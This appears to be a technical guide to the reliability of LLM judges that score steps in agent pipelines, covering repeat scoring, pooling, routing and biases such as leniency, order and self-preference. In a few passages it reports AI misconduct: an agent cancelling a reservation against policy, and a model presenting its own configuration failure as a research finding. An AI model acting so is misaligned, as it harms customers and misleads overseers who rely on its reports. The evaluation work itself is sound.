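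### When to score the same thing again

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from lasting differences between items:

ICC = s_item² / (s_item² + s_run²)

In the example, the ICC is 2.25 / 2.5, or 0.90. Even unlimited repeats would only multiply the standard error by the square root of the ICC, making it 5% smaller here.

Like self-agreement, the ICC only measures repeatability, so adding three points to every score would leave it unchanged. It also depends on how much the items vary. If the planner becomes more consistent and s_item falls to 0.5, the ICC drops to 0.50 even though the judge is as steady as before. For the same reason, a judge can look very reliable on a test set that mixes excellent and terrible work, but much less reliable on the narrower range of outputs that a builder has to tell apart.

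Some published figures come from repeating the agent's attempts rather than the judge's scoring. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774 for repeated attempts at GAIA, a test of general assistants. At 0.304, unlimited repeats would shrink the standard error by 45%, so repeating is well worth considering. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gain. In that study, 16 models attempted 99 programming problems five times each, and a test suite decided whether each program worked. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five times. For the median model, unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error by 14%.

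If the builder repeats anything, it is often better to rerun the model than the judge. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on questions about office documents, scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much when the model answered again as when the judge rescored the same answer.

The best mix of repeated scorings and new plans depends on what a new plan costs. If the plans come from existing logs, each one costs only a judge call, so it is best to score each plan once. But a new plan may require paying for a whole pipeline run. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of repeats from the costs and the two kinds of variance, and the same reasoning applies to a judge. With the invented numbers above, scoring each plan twice is better than collecting more plans only if producing a plan costs more than 18 judge calls.

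All this assumes that the builder wants to know how the planner will do on new questions. Someone who only needs the average for five particular plans, perhaps because a client paid for those five, can ignore the differences between the plans. Scoring each plan four times then gives a standard error of 0.11, and re-runs are the only way to lower it.

Re-runs are also useful when a single verdict has consequences, such as blocking a release. Averaging four scorings of one plan reduces the judge's run noise from 0.5 to 0.25. Yes/no or better/worse verdicts need a majority vote instead, and close cases can take many votes. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of deliberately similar answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that pair. It took 11 votes for a majority to match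 the 50-vote result 95% of the time. Some of this disagreement was probably not noise, because the order of the two answers changed at random between trials and one judge favored whichever came first.

Changing the prompt may remove more noise than voting. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models help with language teaching, had four judge models check 76 pass/fail criteria three times each. With a reference answer and an instruction to reply with the verdict alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict every time on all 76 criteria. When it had to write a critique first, that fell to 92.1% of them. Prompts that asked for a critique also agreed less with human verdicts in a separate comparison. This conflicts with Fan and colleagues' result with Qwen3-8B, so a builder should test both kinds of prompt. Of the 101 cases in which a judge's verdict changed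 between runs, 41 were borderline calls about whether the work was good enough to pass. A clearer description of the passing level might prevent some of those.

Before trusting a repeat test, the builder should check that the judge actually ran again. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeat scores were at first exact copies, because the service relaying the calls had stored the earlier replies and returned them, so the measured run noise was zero. Logging each response's identifier is enough to catch this.

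### Pooling similar steps

A single run of the accounts pipeline produces one search plan and a few extracted figures, which is too little to judge a model on. Pooling combines the scores of similar steps across many runs.

The builder first has to decide which steps are similar. If the pipeline has fixed stages, the log records whether each call came from the planner, the extractor, the calculator or the writer. These labels take no extra work and don't change between analyses, so they are the obvious place to start. An agent that chooses its own steps has no such stages. It may search, write code, test it and search again, all through the same kind of model call.

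One solution is to group steps by their text. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar texts get similar embeddings. A clustering program then looks for dense groups. *Divergent Paths* (2026) does this for up to 50 runs of the same task. It joins the embedding of the agent's action to the embedding of the result. The program determines the number of groups, each with at least five steps. Steps that fit nowhere go into a separate outlier group rather than the nearest group, where they would distort the average.

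*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) combines the two approaches. It finds the recurring actions in the logs and then clusters the outputs of one action. In an example about access control, the final answers fell into one group of 58, one of 37 and three groups with a single answer each. A language model wrote the groups' labels after reading a sample of three traces. Clustering sorts outputs by similarity and doesn't judge their quality, so without an answer key, the user had to say which group was desirable.

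The third option is an LLM annotator, which reads the trace and labels each step by its purpose. This can separate two steps that have similar wording but different purposes. However, the annotator may draw the step boundaries differently if it is run again on the same trace.

Once the groups exist, the builder averages the scores in each group. A plain average measures the quality of a typical extraction, but if one run contains 40 extractions and the others contain four each, it mostly reflects the run with 40. To measure the quality of a typical run, the builder can average within each run first and then across runs, which gives every run the same weight.

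#### Small groups

Suppose the average over all subtasks is 7.0, and a rare subtask, currency conversion, has three scores that average 4.0. It may be a weak spot, or the three cases may have been unlucky. Shrinkage moves a group's average toward the overall average, and it moves small groups further than large ones:

shrunk average = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

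Here τ² is the variance of the true means across subtasks, and V is the square of the group average's standard error. The builder can estimate τ² by subtracting the average V from the variance of the group averages. *PEBS* (2026) uses this weight for differences between human raters, but the formula is much older and also works for subtasks.

With the earlier numbers, three single scores give a V of 2.5/3, or 0.83. If τ² is 1, *w* is 0.55 and the shrunk average is 5.4. If the 4.0 had come from 50 scores, *w* would be 0.95 and the average would move only to 4.1. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends partial pooling especially when some groups have many more items than others, as they nearly always do in agent logs.

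Shrinkage reduces the typical error across subtasks, but it can make the estimate for one of them badly wrong. If currency conversion is broken, the shrunk average of 5.4 makes it look better than it is. The builder should keep the original average and the count next to the shrunk average, and read those three cases. Shrinkage also doesn't remove the judge's bias, because the overall average contains it too.

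#### Several steps from one run

The standard-error formula assumes that items are independent, but steps from the same run often aren't. If Harrow Foods' annual report is a bad scan, the extractor will probably have trouble with every figure in it.

Take 40 extractions from 10 runs, four per run, and suppose that half of the variance in scores comes from differences between runs. The correct variance of the average is then larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

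1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of steps per run and ρ is the share of variance between runs. This is 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5. The 40 extractions are worth about as much as 16 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.40 instead of 0.25.

The builder can calculate the standard error without knowing ρ by averaging the scores within each run and using the 10 run averages. When the runs have very different lengths, a bootstrap is more convenient. The builder draws 10 whole runs at random, allowing repeats, recomputes the average, and does this a thousand times to see how much the average varies.

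Zhou and colleagues show that skipping this correction, by treating five attempts at each of 99 problems as 495 independent results, makes the margin of error for new problems about half its proper size. With correct margins, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighboring entries on their leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

#### Easy and hard cases in one group

Pooling assumes that the steps in a group are alike in the ways that matter for the decision. Suppose a builder wants to replace an expensive model with a cheap one for extracting figures from financial reports. When the figure is in the income statement, both models score 9. When it is buried in a note, the expensive model scores 7 and the cheap one 3.

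If 80% of the figures are easy, the averages are 8.6 and 7.8. The much cheaper model loses nothing on the easy figures and 4 points on the hard ones, but averaging them together leaves a gap of only 0.8, which looks acceptable for the savings. If the builder had averaged each group separately, they could have sent only the easy figures to the cheaper model.

The averages are even more misleading if the two models handled different cases. Suppose hard figures made up 80% of the expensive model's logged cases and 20% of the cheap model's. The expensive model now averages 7.4 and the cheap one still 7.8, so the cheap model looks better even though it isn't better on either kind of figure. Giving both models the same cases prevents this reversal, but the averages still don't show the gap on hard figures.

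Mixing easy and hard figures also widens the spread of scores within the group. For the cheap model, the difference between them alone gives a standard deviation of 2.4, so the group's average needs more scores to become reliable. A wide spread, or scores that cluster around two values, is a good reason to look for a way to split the group. If the builder will use the groups to choose models, the split should depend on something known before the step runs, such as whether the request is for a line in a note. But every split leaves fewer scores in each group, so it may not be worthwhile with only a dozen scores in total.

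### Partial routing

*Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026) turns pooled scores into instructions for an agent. An expensive lead model does a long task, and the problem is deciding which parts, if any, it should hand to a cheaper worker model.

Their main experiment uses ViBench, in which an agent builds a web application from a written specification. Another agent then tests the application in a browser and gives it a score from 0 to 100. GLM 5.2 was the lead and MiniMax M3 the worker. The method has four stages:

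1. Each model builds the same five applications alone. This produces ten traces with 1,055 steps.
2. An LLM annotator reads the traces one after another and assigns every step to a subtask, adding a new subtask when nothing fits. A final call merges duplicates. The result was nine subtasks, such as project scaffold, backend logic, and markup and styling.
3. For each application and subtask, an LLM judge compares the two models' steps, which carry only the labels A and B, and scores both from 0 to 10. A program adds up what each model's steps cost.
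4. A formula turns the costs and scores into one of three tiers for each subtask: delegate, decide case by case (conditional), or keep. The lead reads the tiers in its prompt.

The judge gives each subtask one score per application, so each subtask's average rests on at most five scores per model, even though there are 1,055 steps. Verification alone covers 533 steps, but this doesn't make its score more certain than the others, because the steps aren't scored separately.

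The formula weighs a saving against a risk. The saving is the share of the cost that the worker would avoid. The risk is the average of two numbers, the mean drop in quality when the worker replaces the lead and the worst drop on any application, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A setting called delta controls the balance:

D = delta × saving − (1 − delta) × risk

The lead should delegate the subtask if D is at least 0.15 and keep it if D is −0.15 or lower. Between those values, the decision is conditional.

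For backend logic, the worker's steps cost $0.027 per application and the lead's cost $0.117, so using the worker saves 77%. The mean drop in quality was 0.24 and the largest was 0.45, which gives a risk of 0.34.

| Delta | Saving part | Risk part | D | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.077 | 0.306 | −0.229 | Keep |
| 0.40 | 0.308 | 0.204 | 0.104 | Conditional |
| 0.75 | 0.578 | 0.085 | 0.493 | Delegate |

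About two thirds of that risk comes from the application with the worst drop. The standard-error formula doesn't cover a worst case, and the worst drop tends to grow as the builder adds applications, even if the worker performs no worse on them.

#### How stable the scores were

Arya and Jain had the judge score the same steps four more times. The intraclass correlation was 0.97, and the subtask averages had standard deviations of at most 0.3 points, while the models differed by around two points on several subtasks. This variation between runs is negligible by the standards of this section. Swapping the labels A and B on one application changed its scores by 0.21 points on average.

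The groups were less stable than the scores. Four repeats of the annotation from scratch each gave eight or nine subtasks. Arya and Jain matched each original subtask with its closest counterpart and measured the share of their combined steps that belonged to only one of them. This share averaged 0.20 but was 0.64 for client-side scripting, so the steps under that name largely changed from one attempt to the next. Client-side scripting also seems to mix easy and hard work, since the lead's scores on it ranged from 1 to 9. A rule that catches widely scattered scores, among other signs of low confidence, classed the subtask as conditional at every setting.

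These results don't show that the scores were right. Arya and Jain never checked the subtasks or the scores against human labels, as they acknowledge. The judge also saw the final test results. It was told to use them only where a test plausibly depended on the subtask, but hindsight bias may still have lowered the scores for the worker's steps, because the worker's applications did much worse overall (46.9 against 70.2 on later ones). The high ICC could also be partly due to the judge reading the same test results five times.

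#### Whether the tiers helped

Arya and Jain then tried the tiers on ten new ViBench applications, running each three times. They also made a similar profile for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks with pass/fail tests. There, they ran 23 new tasks twice each, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the lead and GPT-6 Luna as the worker. In the unguided version, the lead could delegate but had no list of subtasks or tiers. In the plan-only version, it had the list of subtasks but no worker.

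| Method | ViBench score | Cost per application | Terminal-Bench passes | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead alone | 70.2 | $0.83 | 54.3% | $1.17 |
| Plan only | 68.9 | $0.50 | 58.7% | $0.99 |
| Unguided delegation | 75.6 | $0.59 | 54.3% | $1.07 |
| Delta 0.10 | 65.4 | $0.60 | 54.3% | $0.98 |
| Delta 0.40 | 72.9 | $0.66 | 54.3% | $1.08 |
| Delta 0.75 | 78.5 | $0.67 | 60.9% | $1.19 |

At a delta of 0.75, partial routing beat the lead alone by 8.3 points on ViBench and cost 19% less. Most of that gain came from having a worker at all, because unguided delegation already beat the lead alone by 5.4 points. Arya and Jain suggest that the worker helps by starting each job with a fresh context, which leaves less old material in the lead's context. On Terminal-Bench, the improvement from 54.3% to 60.9% is three more passes in 46 runs.

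The most cautious setting, a delta of 0.10, did worst. The lead kept or hesitated over everything, and the ViBench score fell to 65.4, below what the lead scored alone. If the judge's scores were a good guide to risk, the setting that gives them the most weight should have protected quality. With only ten applications, chance may explain some of this result.

The results at the best setting, a delta of 0.75, provide little evidence about the judge, because its scores could hardly affect the tiers there. The smallest saving among the nine subtasks was 0.61, so even the highest possible risk, 1, would give D = 0.75 × 0.61 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.21, which still means delegate. The only exceptions are planning and wrap-up, which the lead always keeps, and subtasks that the low-confidence rule makes conditional. Arya and Jain report that all four repeat scorings produced the same tiers at this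 setting, but the arithmetic nearly guarantees that. The quality scores had real influence at deltas of 0.10 and 0.40, where partial routing scored lower on the new ViBench applications than unguided delegation.

The three settings did much better on the five applications used to build the profile, beating unguided delegation by 12 to 16 points. At 0.75, the lead was 15.2 points, compared with 2.9 on the new applications. The difference could be chance, given only five applications, or the profile may fit them too closely. In either case, a builder should test such a policy on tasks that weren't used to make it, and should include a version that keeps the same list of subtasks but sets the tiers from cost alone. If that version does just as well, the judge's scores aren't contributing much.

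### Using agreement between models instead of a judge

Pooling is also possible without a judge. *Routing with Generated Data* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CASCAL, which selects the models that should answer a question without any correct answers to learn from. It uses agreement among models as a sign of correctness.

In CASCAL, a language model writes thousands of practice questions, and six candidate models answer them. Each model's score on a question is the total confidence of all the models that gave the same answer, including its own. In the paper's illustration, two models answer A with confidences of 0.86 and 0.82, one answers B with 0.64, and one answers C with 0.71. The two models that chose A each get 1.68, while the other two get 0.64 and 0.71.

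CASCAL then identifies each model's strengths. For each model, it clusters the questions on which that model agreed with the majority, using their embeddings, and then merges clusters that nearly coincide between models. Within each cluster, which might correspond to calculus or atomic physics, it ranks the models by their average agreement score. It assigns a new question to the nearest cluster, and that cluster's top three models answer it and vote on the result.

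Niu and colleagues tested this on four sets of exam-style and reasoning questions and found that agreement was a better guide than unreliable labels but worse than good ones. When a small model, Exaone 3.5, wrote the practice questions, CASCAL reached an average accuracy of 61.1% with a pool of larger models. Two methods that also used Exaone's answers as labels reached 57.1% and 58.9%. With real questions and correct answers, the better of those two rose to 65.6%, while CASCAL, which ignores the answers, reached 63.6%.

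Using 20,000 of Exaone's questions instead of 5,000 raised accuracy only from 61.1% to 61.2%. Keeping only the questions on which the two strongest models and at most two others agreed with the majority raised it to 62.3%, with fewer than 20,000 questions. The random error was already small, and the remaining error depended on which questions were in the pool.

These were final answers to questions, not steps in a pipeline. The method needs answers that either match or don't, so it could work for the extractor or the calculator in the accounts pipeline, but not for search plans, since two good plans may have no words in common. If most of the models copy cash interest paid instead of interest expense, they will get high scores, and the one model that read the right line will get the lowest score.

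### When steady verdicts give unsteady groups

Two judges can agree on most individual verdicts but much less on averages. Edgell and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 give pass/fail verdicts on the same 326 criteria for the same answers. The judges agreed 92.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. The criteria belonged to 11 areas of teaching skill, such as planning lessons and giving feedback. When the researchers ranked the areas by pass rate, the two judges' rankings had a correlation of only 0.196, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

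Edgell and colleagues explain that nearly all the areas had high pass rates, so tiny differences decided their order. This is consistent with the numbers, since 326 criteria in 11 areas is about 30 per area. The judges disagreed on about 25 criteria, or two or three per area, and each disagreement moves an area's pass rate by about three percentage points. If the areas are only a few points apart, that is enough to change their order. The correlation is also very uncertain with only 11 areas. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with any value from about −0.5 to 0.7.

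Edgell and colleagues consider the agreement on single criteria more informative, and I agree when the aim is to check the judge's individual verdicts. But someone who wants to know which area needs work would get a different answer from each judge. A builder who ranks subtasks by their pooled scores can have the same problem. Averages of 8.1, 8.3 and 8.4 with standard errors of 0.35 don't establish an order, no matter how many times the judge repeats its verdicts.

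## Systematic errors that repetition does not remove

Repeating and pooling scores reduces random variation, but if a judge makes the same kind of mistake every time, the average will still be wrong. In Im's study of customer-service agents, the judge nearly always gave the same verdict when repeated, but it matched the benchmark's own scoring only a little over half the time. Most of its mistakes were passing bad work.

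### A judge that passed nearly everything

Im had two OpenAI models handle 90 airline and retail requests from the successor to τ-bench, with 24 runs per request. In each of the 2,160 episodes, the agent talked to a simulated customer and could change a database of bookings or orders. Four evaluators then scored every episode:

1. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
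2. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls.
3. The same judge reads the company's policy document as well.
4. A simple rule, which needs no model, passes an episode if the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, or left it alone when the task didn't.

The judge and the benchmark disagreed on 946 episodes. The judge passed 929 that the benchmark had failed, which is 92.3% of all the benchmark's failures, and failed 17 that the benchmark had passed. In one typical episode, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow them to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge passes the episode.

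Benchmarks also contain errors, so two people labeled 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 episodes.

On the first question, the judge agreed with the human labels 58.4% of the time. Passing every episode would have scored 56.8%. Im also reports a false-pass figure of 0.399 and a false-fail figure of 0.018. These two figures and the agreement rate add up to one, so they are shares of all episodes. People failed only about 43% of episodes, so the judge passed about 92% of the bad ones, not 40%.

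Im also tested stronger judges on the 120 labeled episodes. The table gives those results as shares of the bad and good episodes, where a good episode is one in which the agent handled the request correctly. A forbidden write is a database change the agent should not have made. The people confirmed 11 forbidden writes and found 55 episodes correct on all three questions.

| Evaluator | Bad episodes passed | Good episodes failed | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
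|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 2% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 89% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0% | 74% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 50% | 3% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 16% | 20% | 0 | 9 |

The judges here read full transcripts, while the main experiment shortened long ones. The additional text helped GPT-4.1 mini only slightly, reducing the share of bad episodes it passes from 92% to 89%.

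GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, was far less lenient but still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. Giving it the policy document made it stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. It then caught all 11 forbidden writes but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes. Its agreement with people on task correctness fell from 73.7% to 58.0%, about what a judge would get by passing every episode.

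The simple rule did better than most of the judges, but unlike them, it used the answer key to check whether each task called for a change. It also caught every forbidden write by definition, since these were the episodes in which the agent made a change when the answer key called for none, and the rule fails all such episodes. It missed 25 episodes in which a change was due but the agent got the content or timing wrong. Im suggests that a real service could list which types of request should lead to a change. That would work for a question about baggage, but whether a cancellation should go through depends on the ticket.

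The human labels are weakest on policy compliance. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, initially agreed on 65% of episodes. They agreed on 74% after meeting to clarify the criteria, but kappa stayed at about 0.3. None of the four evaluators matched the final labels on this question as often as a rule that always answers "compliant", so the study can't rank them on it. On the other two questions, the ranking held when Im used only the labels that both annotators had agreed on independently.

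The study also contains a systematic error in the opposite direction. In some runs, another model checked each database change before the agent could make it, but this checker read only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, the order's status appeared at character 950, and the checker rejected a valid change five times, mostly on the grounds that nobody had confirmed the status. Repeating the check couldn't help, because the status was still missing from the text the checker read.

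### Leniency

Other studies of whole runs have found the same tendency to pass bad work. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges on computer-use agents, wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails three to one overall and about two to one among the strongest judges. The judges relied far more on the agent's own account of its work than on the screenshots, so they tended to pass failed runs that ended with a claim of success.

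An agent's account of its work can be wrong and still sound convincing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment run by GPT-6 Astra. The model set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge that read only the write-up could easily accept that finding.

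A lenient judge tends to inflate the scores of steps whose failures look like successes. In the accounts pipeline, the checker is the most exposed to this error. If it writes "all figures match the filing" without opening the filing, a lenient judge will pass it, and the checker's average score will look excellent. Errors that are visible in the output, such as a blank field, are easier to catch.

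Builders often try to fix leniency by adding worked examples to the prompt. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026) tested this on judges of chart-editing code and measured specificity, here the share of faulty edits the judge rejects. Four examples raised it from 64.0% to 84.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 69.6% to 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Two weaker judges gained about four points each, and a third didn't improve. Rejecting more faulty work is only useful if the judge doesn't also start rejecting sound work, as Sol did, so the builder has to measure both rejection rates.

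Raw agreement can hide a judge's leniency when most test outputs are sound. For this reason, Google's guidance on auditing judges recommends measures such as kappa, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The test set also needs enough bad outputs to measure recall.

Telling the judge to be strict can cause other errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a field report, describes an agent that correctly flagged an invalid clause in a services contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation, though sound, lacked a particular phrase from the reference answer.

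### Length and polish

Judges may also reward writing that is long or looks professional. The size of the length effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on comparisons of chatbot answers and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge).

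*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this more directly by adding the same harmless padding to answers. Its measure of bias toward the padded answer was 0.547 for a small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. This is better evidence about padding because nothing else about the answer changes. In ordinary answers, length and quality vary together, so a judge that favored length could still have a correlation near zero if the longer answers were slightly worse on average. Norman and colleagues also used only one prompt and switched off the judges' built-in reasoning, and they warn against assuming the problem has gone away.

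Polish can hide faults in the same way. In the field report, judges scoring code gave too much credit for tidy names, clean structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects they could find only by working out what the code would do when run.

These biases matter most for steps that produce prose. An extractor that outputs "20 million, page 84" has little room for padding, but a planner can turn three searches into a page of headings and explanations. A judge biased toward thoroughness will favor the wordier of two planners, even if both run the same searches. *BabelJudge* tests for the equivalent bias on whole runs by adding useless steps to a good run and counting how often the judge prefers the longer version.

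Google recommends giving each criterion to a separate judge, so that good formatting can't raise the score for accuracy. This is sensible, but Lagonsin's article gives no measurements of how well it works. Where the pipeline allows it, removing the variation before judging is a stronger remedy. For example, a program can reduce each plan to a plain list of searches. If the builder wants to score the explanation too, they can log its length and check whether the preferred model wins only when it writes more.

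### Order of presentation

A judge comparing two outputs may favor whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% when the judge saw every pair in both orders. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, where one position won about 69% of the time.

Qwen 3 8B also had the highest repeatability of the judges tested, at 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a gap of 12.5 points. A judge that always picks the same position gives perfectly repeatable verdicts as long as the builder never changes the order.

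The same model can favor the first answer in one study and the second in another. GPT-4o mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in Yagubyan's small study. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared summaries in both orders, it picked whichever summary was shown second on 273 pairs and whichever was shown first on only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second both times on 794 pairs and the first both times on one, although its bias in Norman and colleagues' test was only 4.1 points. A builder therefore can't apply a correction from a published study to a different task.

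*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the order of two answers matters most when they are similar in quality. This is usually the case when comparing two decent planners. Order also tends to matter more on hard questions. When Norman and colleagues moved from chatbot answers to a harder set with objectively correct verdicts, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from about 9% to 17%, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more consistent.

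The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict reverses. This works almost by definition, since a judge that always picks the first answer will produce only ties. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar method raised consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the method requires twice as many judge calls.

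If the builder only needs an overall winner, a cheaper option is to randomize the order, so that each candidate comes first about half the time. *DIAL* (2026) goes further and estimates the order effect statistically. It builds on a standard model of paired comparisons, which with an extra term for order looks like this:

log-odds that A wins = quality of A − quality of B + order effect

The model adds the order effect when A comes first and subtracts it when A comes second. Because the order varies between comparisons, the model can separate the order effect from the difference in quality. The effect can depend on the judge, the task and the difficulty, so a single estimate for a whole pipeline may fit none of its subtasks well.

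Scoring one output at a time doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the rubric has an order too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests whether scores change with the order of the possible scores or the criteria in the prompt. Its balanced method rotates the list so that every score appears equally often in every position, which takes ten versions of the prompt for a five-point scale. Repeating an identical prompt would reproduce any order effect each time, but a builder who already plans to score something several times can rotate the list between runs without adding runs.

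### Preference for its own or related models' output

Many judges score their own model's output higher than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight did this, including two Qwen models whose answers ranked last overall.

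Part of the 1.22-place shift comes from how the study calculates it. When another judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the other seven answers down by a seventh as much on average. After correcting for this, a judge moves its own answer up by about 1.07 places, which is still a large shift in a list of eight.

The evidence on whether judges favor their own output is mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only 8 of 20 models favored themselves, while 9 marked themselves down and 3 showed no measurable bias either way. DeepSeek-V3.2 was among the most self-favoring, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down the most. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), apparently describing the same study, reports that more capable models were no less prone to this bias. Capability seems to help more in reducing bias from the order of answers and from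 padding.

A judge model's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure because a fair judge should prefer its own answers when they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies did not separate the bias from this justified preference. If a strong model beats a weak one on every question, a fair judge would choose the strong model's answer every time, even if the judge were the strong model.

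Comparing a model's output with work that people have judged better would avoid this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. If a model prefers its own output on such a task to an employee's acceptable version, quality can't explain the choice. The same check would suit pipelines in which a model reviews its own draft and decides whether to keep it or use a person's version.

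One proposed explanation for self-preference is that judges favor text they find predictable, and a model's own writing is usually predictable to it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges favor such text. But predictability probably isn't the whole cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on a set of coding problems, though only 1.03 on health questions. These judges were checking outputs against yes/no rubric criteria, so using such criteria doesn't remove the bias either.

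The preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text, and found that 9 of 12 pairings between different models built on Qwen showed a preference for the related model. A builder who uses a large model to judge a small one from the same company may therefore get biased scores. This bias could also have affected Im's results, since all of the agents and judges came from OpenAI. Im's study can't separate general leniency from a preference for related models.

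Hiding who wrote an answer from the judge is easy and worth doing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labeling work as the judge's own or as someone else's can bias its verdict in either direction. But hiding names isn't enough, because knowing who wrote the answers didn't explain the preference in the medical study.

The more reliable precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than any of the candidates. The reason is mostly logical, since a judge can't favor models from its own family if none are being compared, although it may still favor one candidate's style for other reasons. If the candidates come from every major family, the builder can use several judges, but this helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

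### Knowledge of the final result

Because of hindsight bias, a judge whose input includes a run's outcome may grade the earlier steps to match it. For example, it may give a reasonable search a low score because the search found nothing.

There is little direct evidence of how much this changes step scores. The closest comes from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which told judges that an earlier expert review had failed the work, and gave them tools to check it themselves. In one example, an agent had copied a database to a new system, and the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge scored the work 0.99 without the false review but 0.70 with it, because it gave the review more weight than its own check. A final result isn't quite the same as an expert's verdict, and unlike this false review it is usually true, but it could influence a judge in much the same way.

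Judges also miss many faults in runs that reach a correct final answer. In Mohammadi's tests, cited by Im, they caught 45% of these faults. Hindsight bias could explain this, but a fault that doesn't change the answer may also be harder to see.

When a judge scores individual steps, one component's average score can depend on how well another component performs. Suppose the extractor copies the right figures in two runs, but the writer garbles the reply in the second. If the judge sees each run's reply while scoring the extraction, it may give the extractions 8 and 6, although they are identical. Replacing the writer with a better one would then appear to improve the extractor.

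Hiding the result from the judge removes this source of error entirely, and the builder can still combine the result with the judge's score afterwards, as with the test results in Yan and colleagues' experiment. To measure how much the result affects a particular judge's scores, the builder can have it score a sample of steps twice, once with a successful ending attached and once with a failed one. Any average difference comes from the ending, because the steps are the same.

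### When a bias cancels in a comparison

Suppose a builder is choosing between two planners for the accounts pipeline. Only Planner X comes from the same model family as the judge, and Planner Y is slightly better. The judge scores every plan 0.8 points too high, and adds another 0.5 points to Planner X's plans because of the shared family.

| | Planner X | Planner Y | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
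| True average | 7.0 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| With leniency only | 7.8 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| With leniency and family preference | 8.3 | 8.1 | −0.2 |

The leniency cancels because it raises both scores equally, but the family preference remains and reverses the result. Adding more data makes the builder more confident in the wrong answer. If the difference between the two planners' scores on a question has a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error after 1,000 questions is about 0.05. X's false lead of 0.2 is then about four standard errors from zero, which would make the builder almost certain that X is better.

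A judge from Y's family with an equally strong preference would put Y ahead by 0.8. Averaging the two leads gives the correct value, 0.3, only because the example makes the preferences equal. The study of 20 models suggests that such preferences are rarely equal and that some judges would mark their own model down. A judge from a third family is safer.

Leniency cancels less neatly when the judge gives pass/fail verdicts. If a candidate's true defect rate is *d*, the judge flags a share of its outputs equal to

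recall × *d* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *d*)

When recall and the false-alarm rate are the same for both candidates, subtracting one candidate's share from the other's gives

measured gap = (recall − false-alarm rate) × true gap

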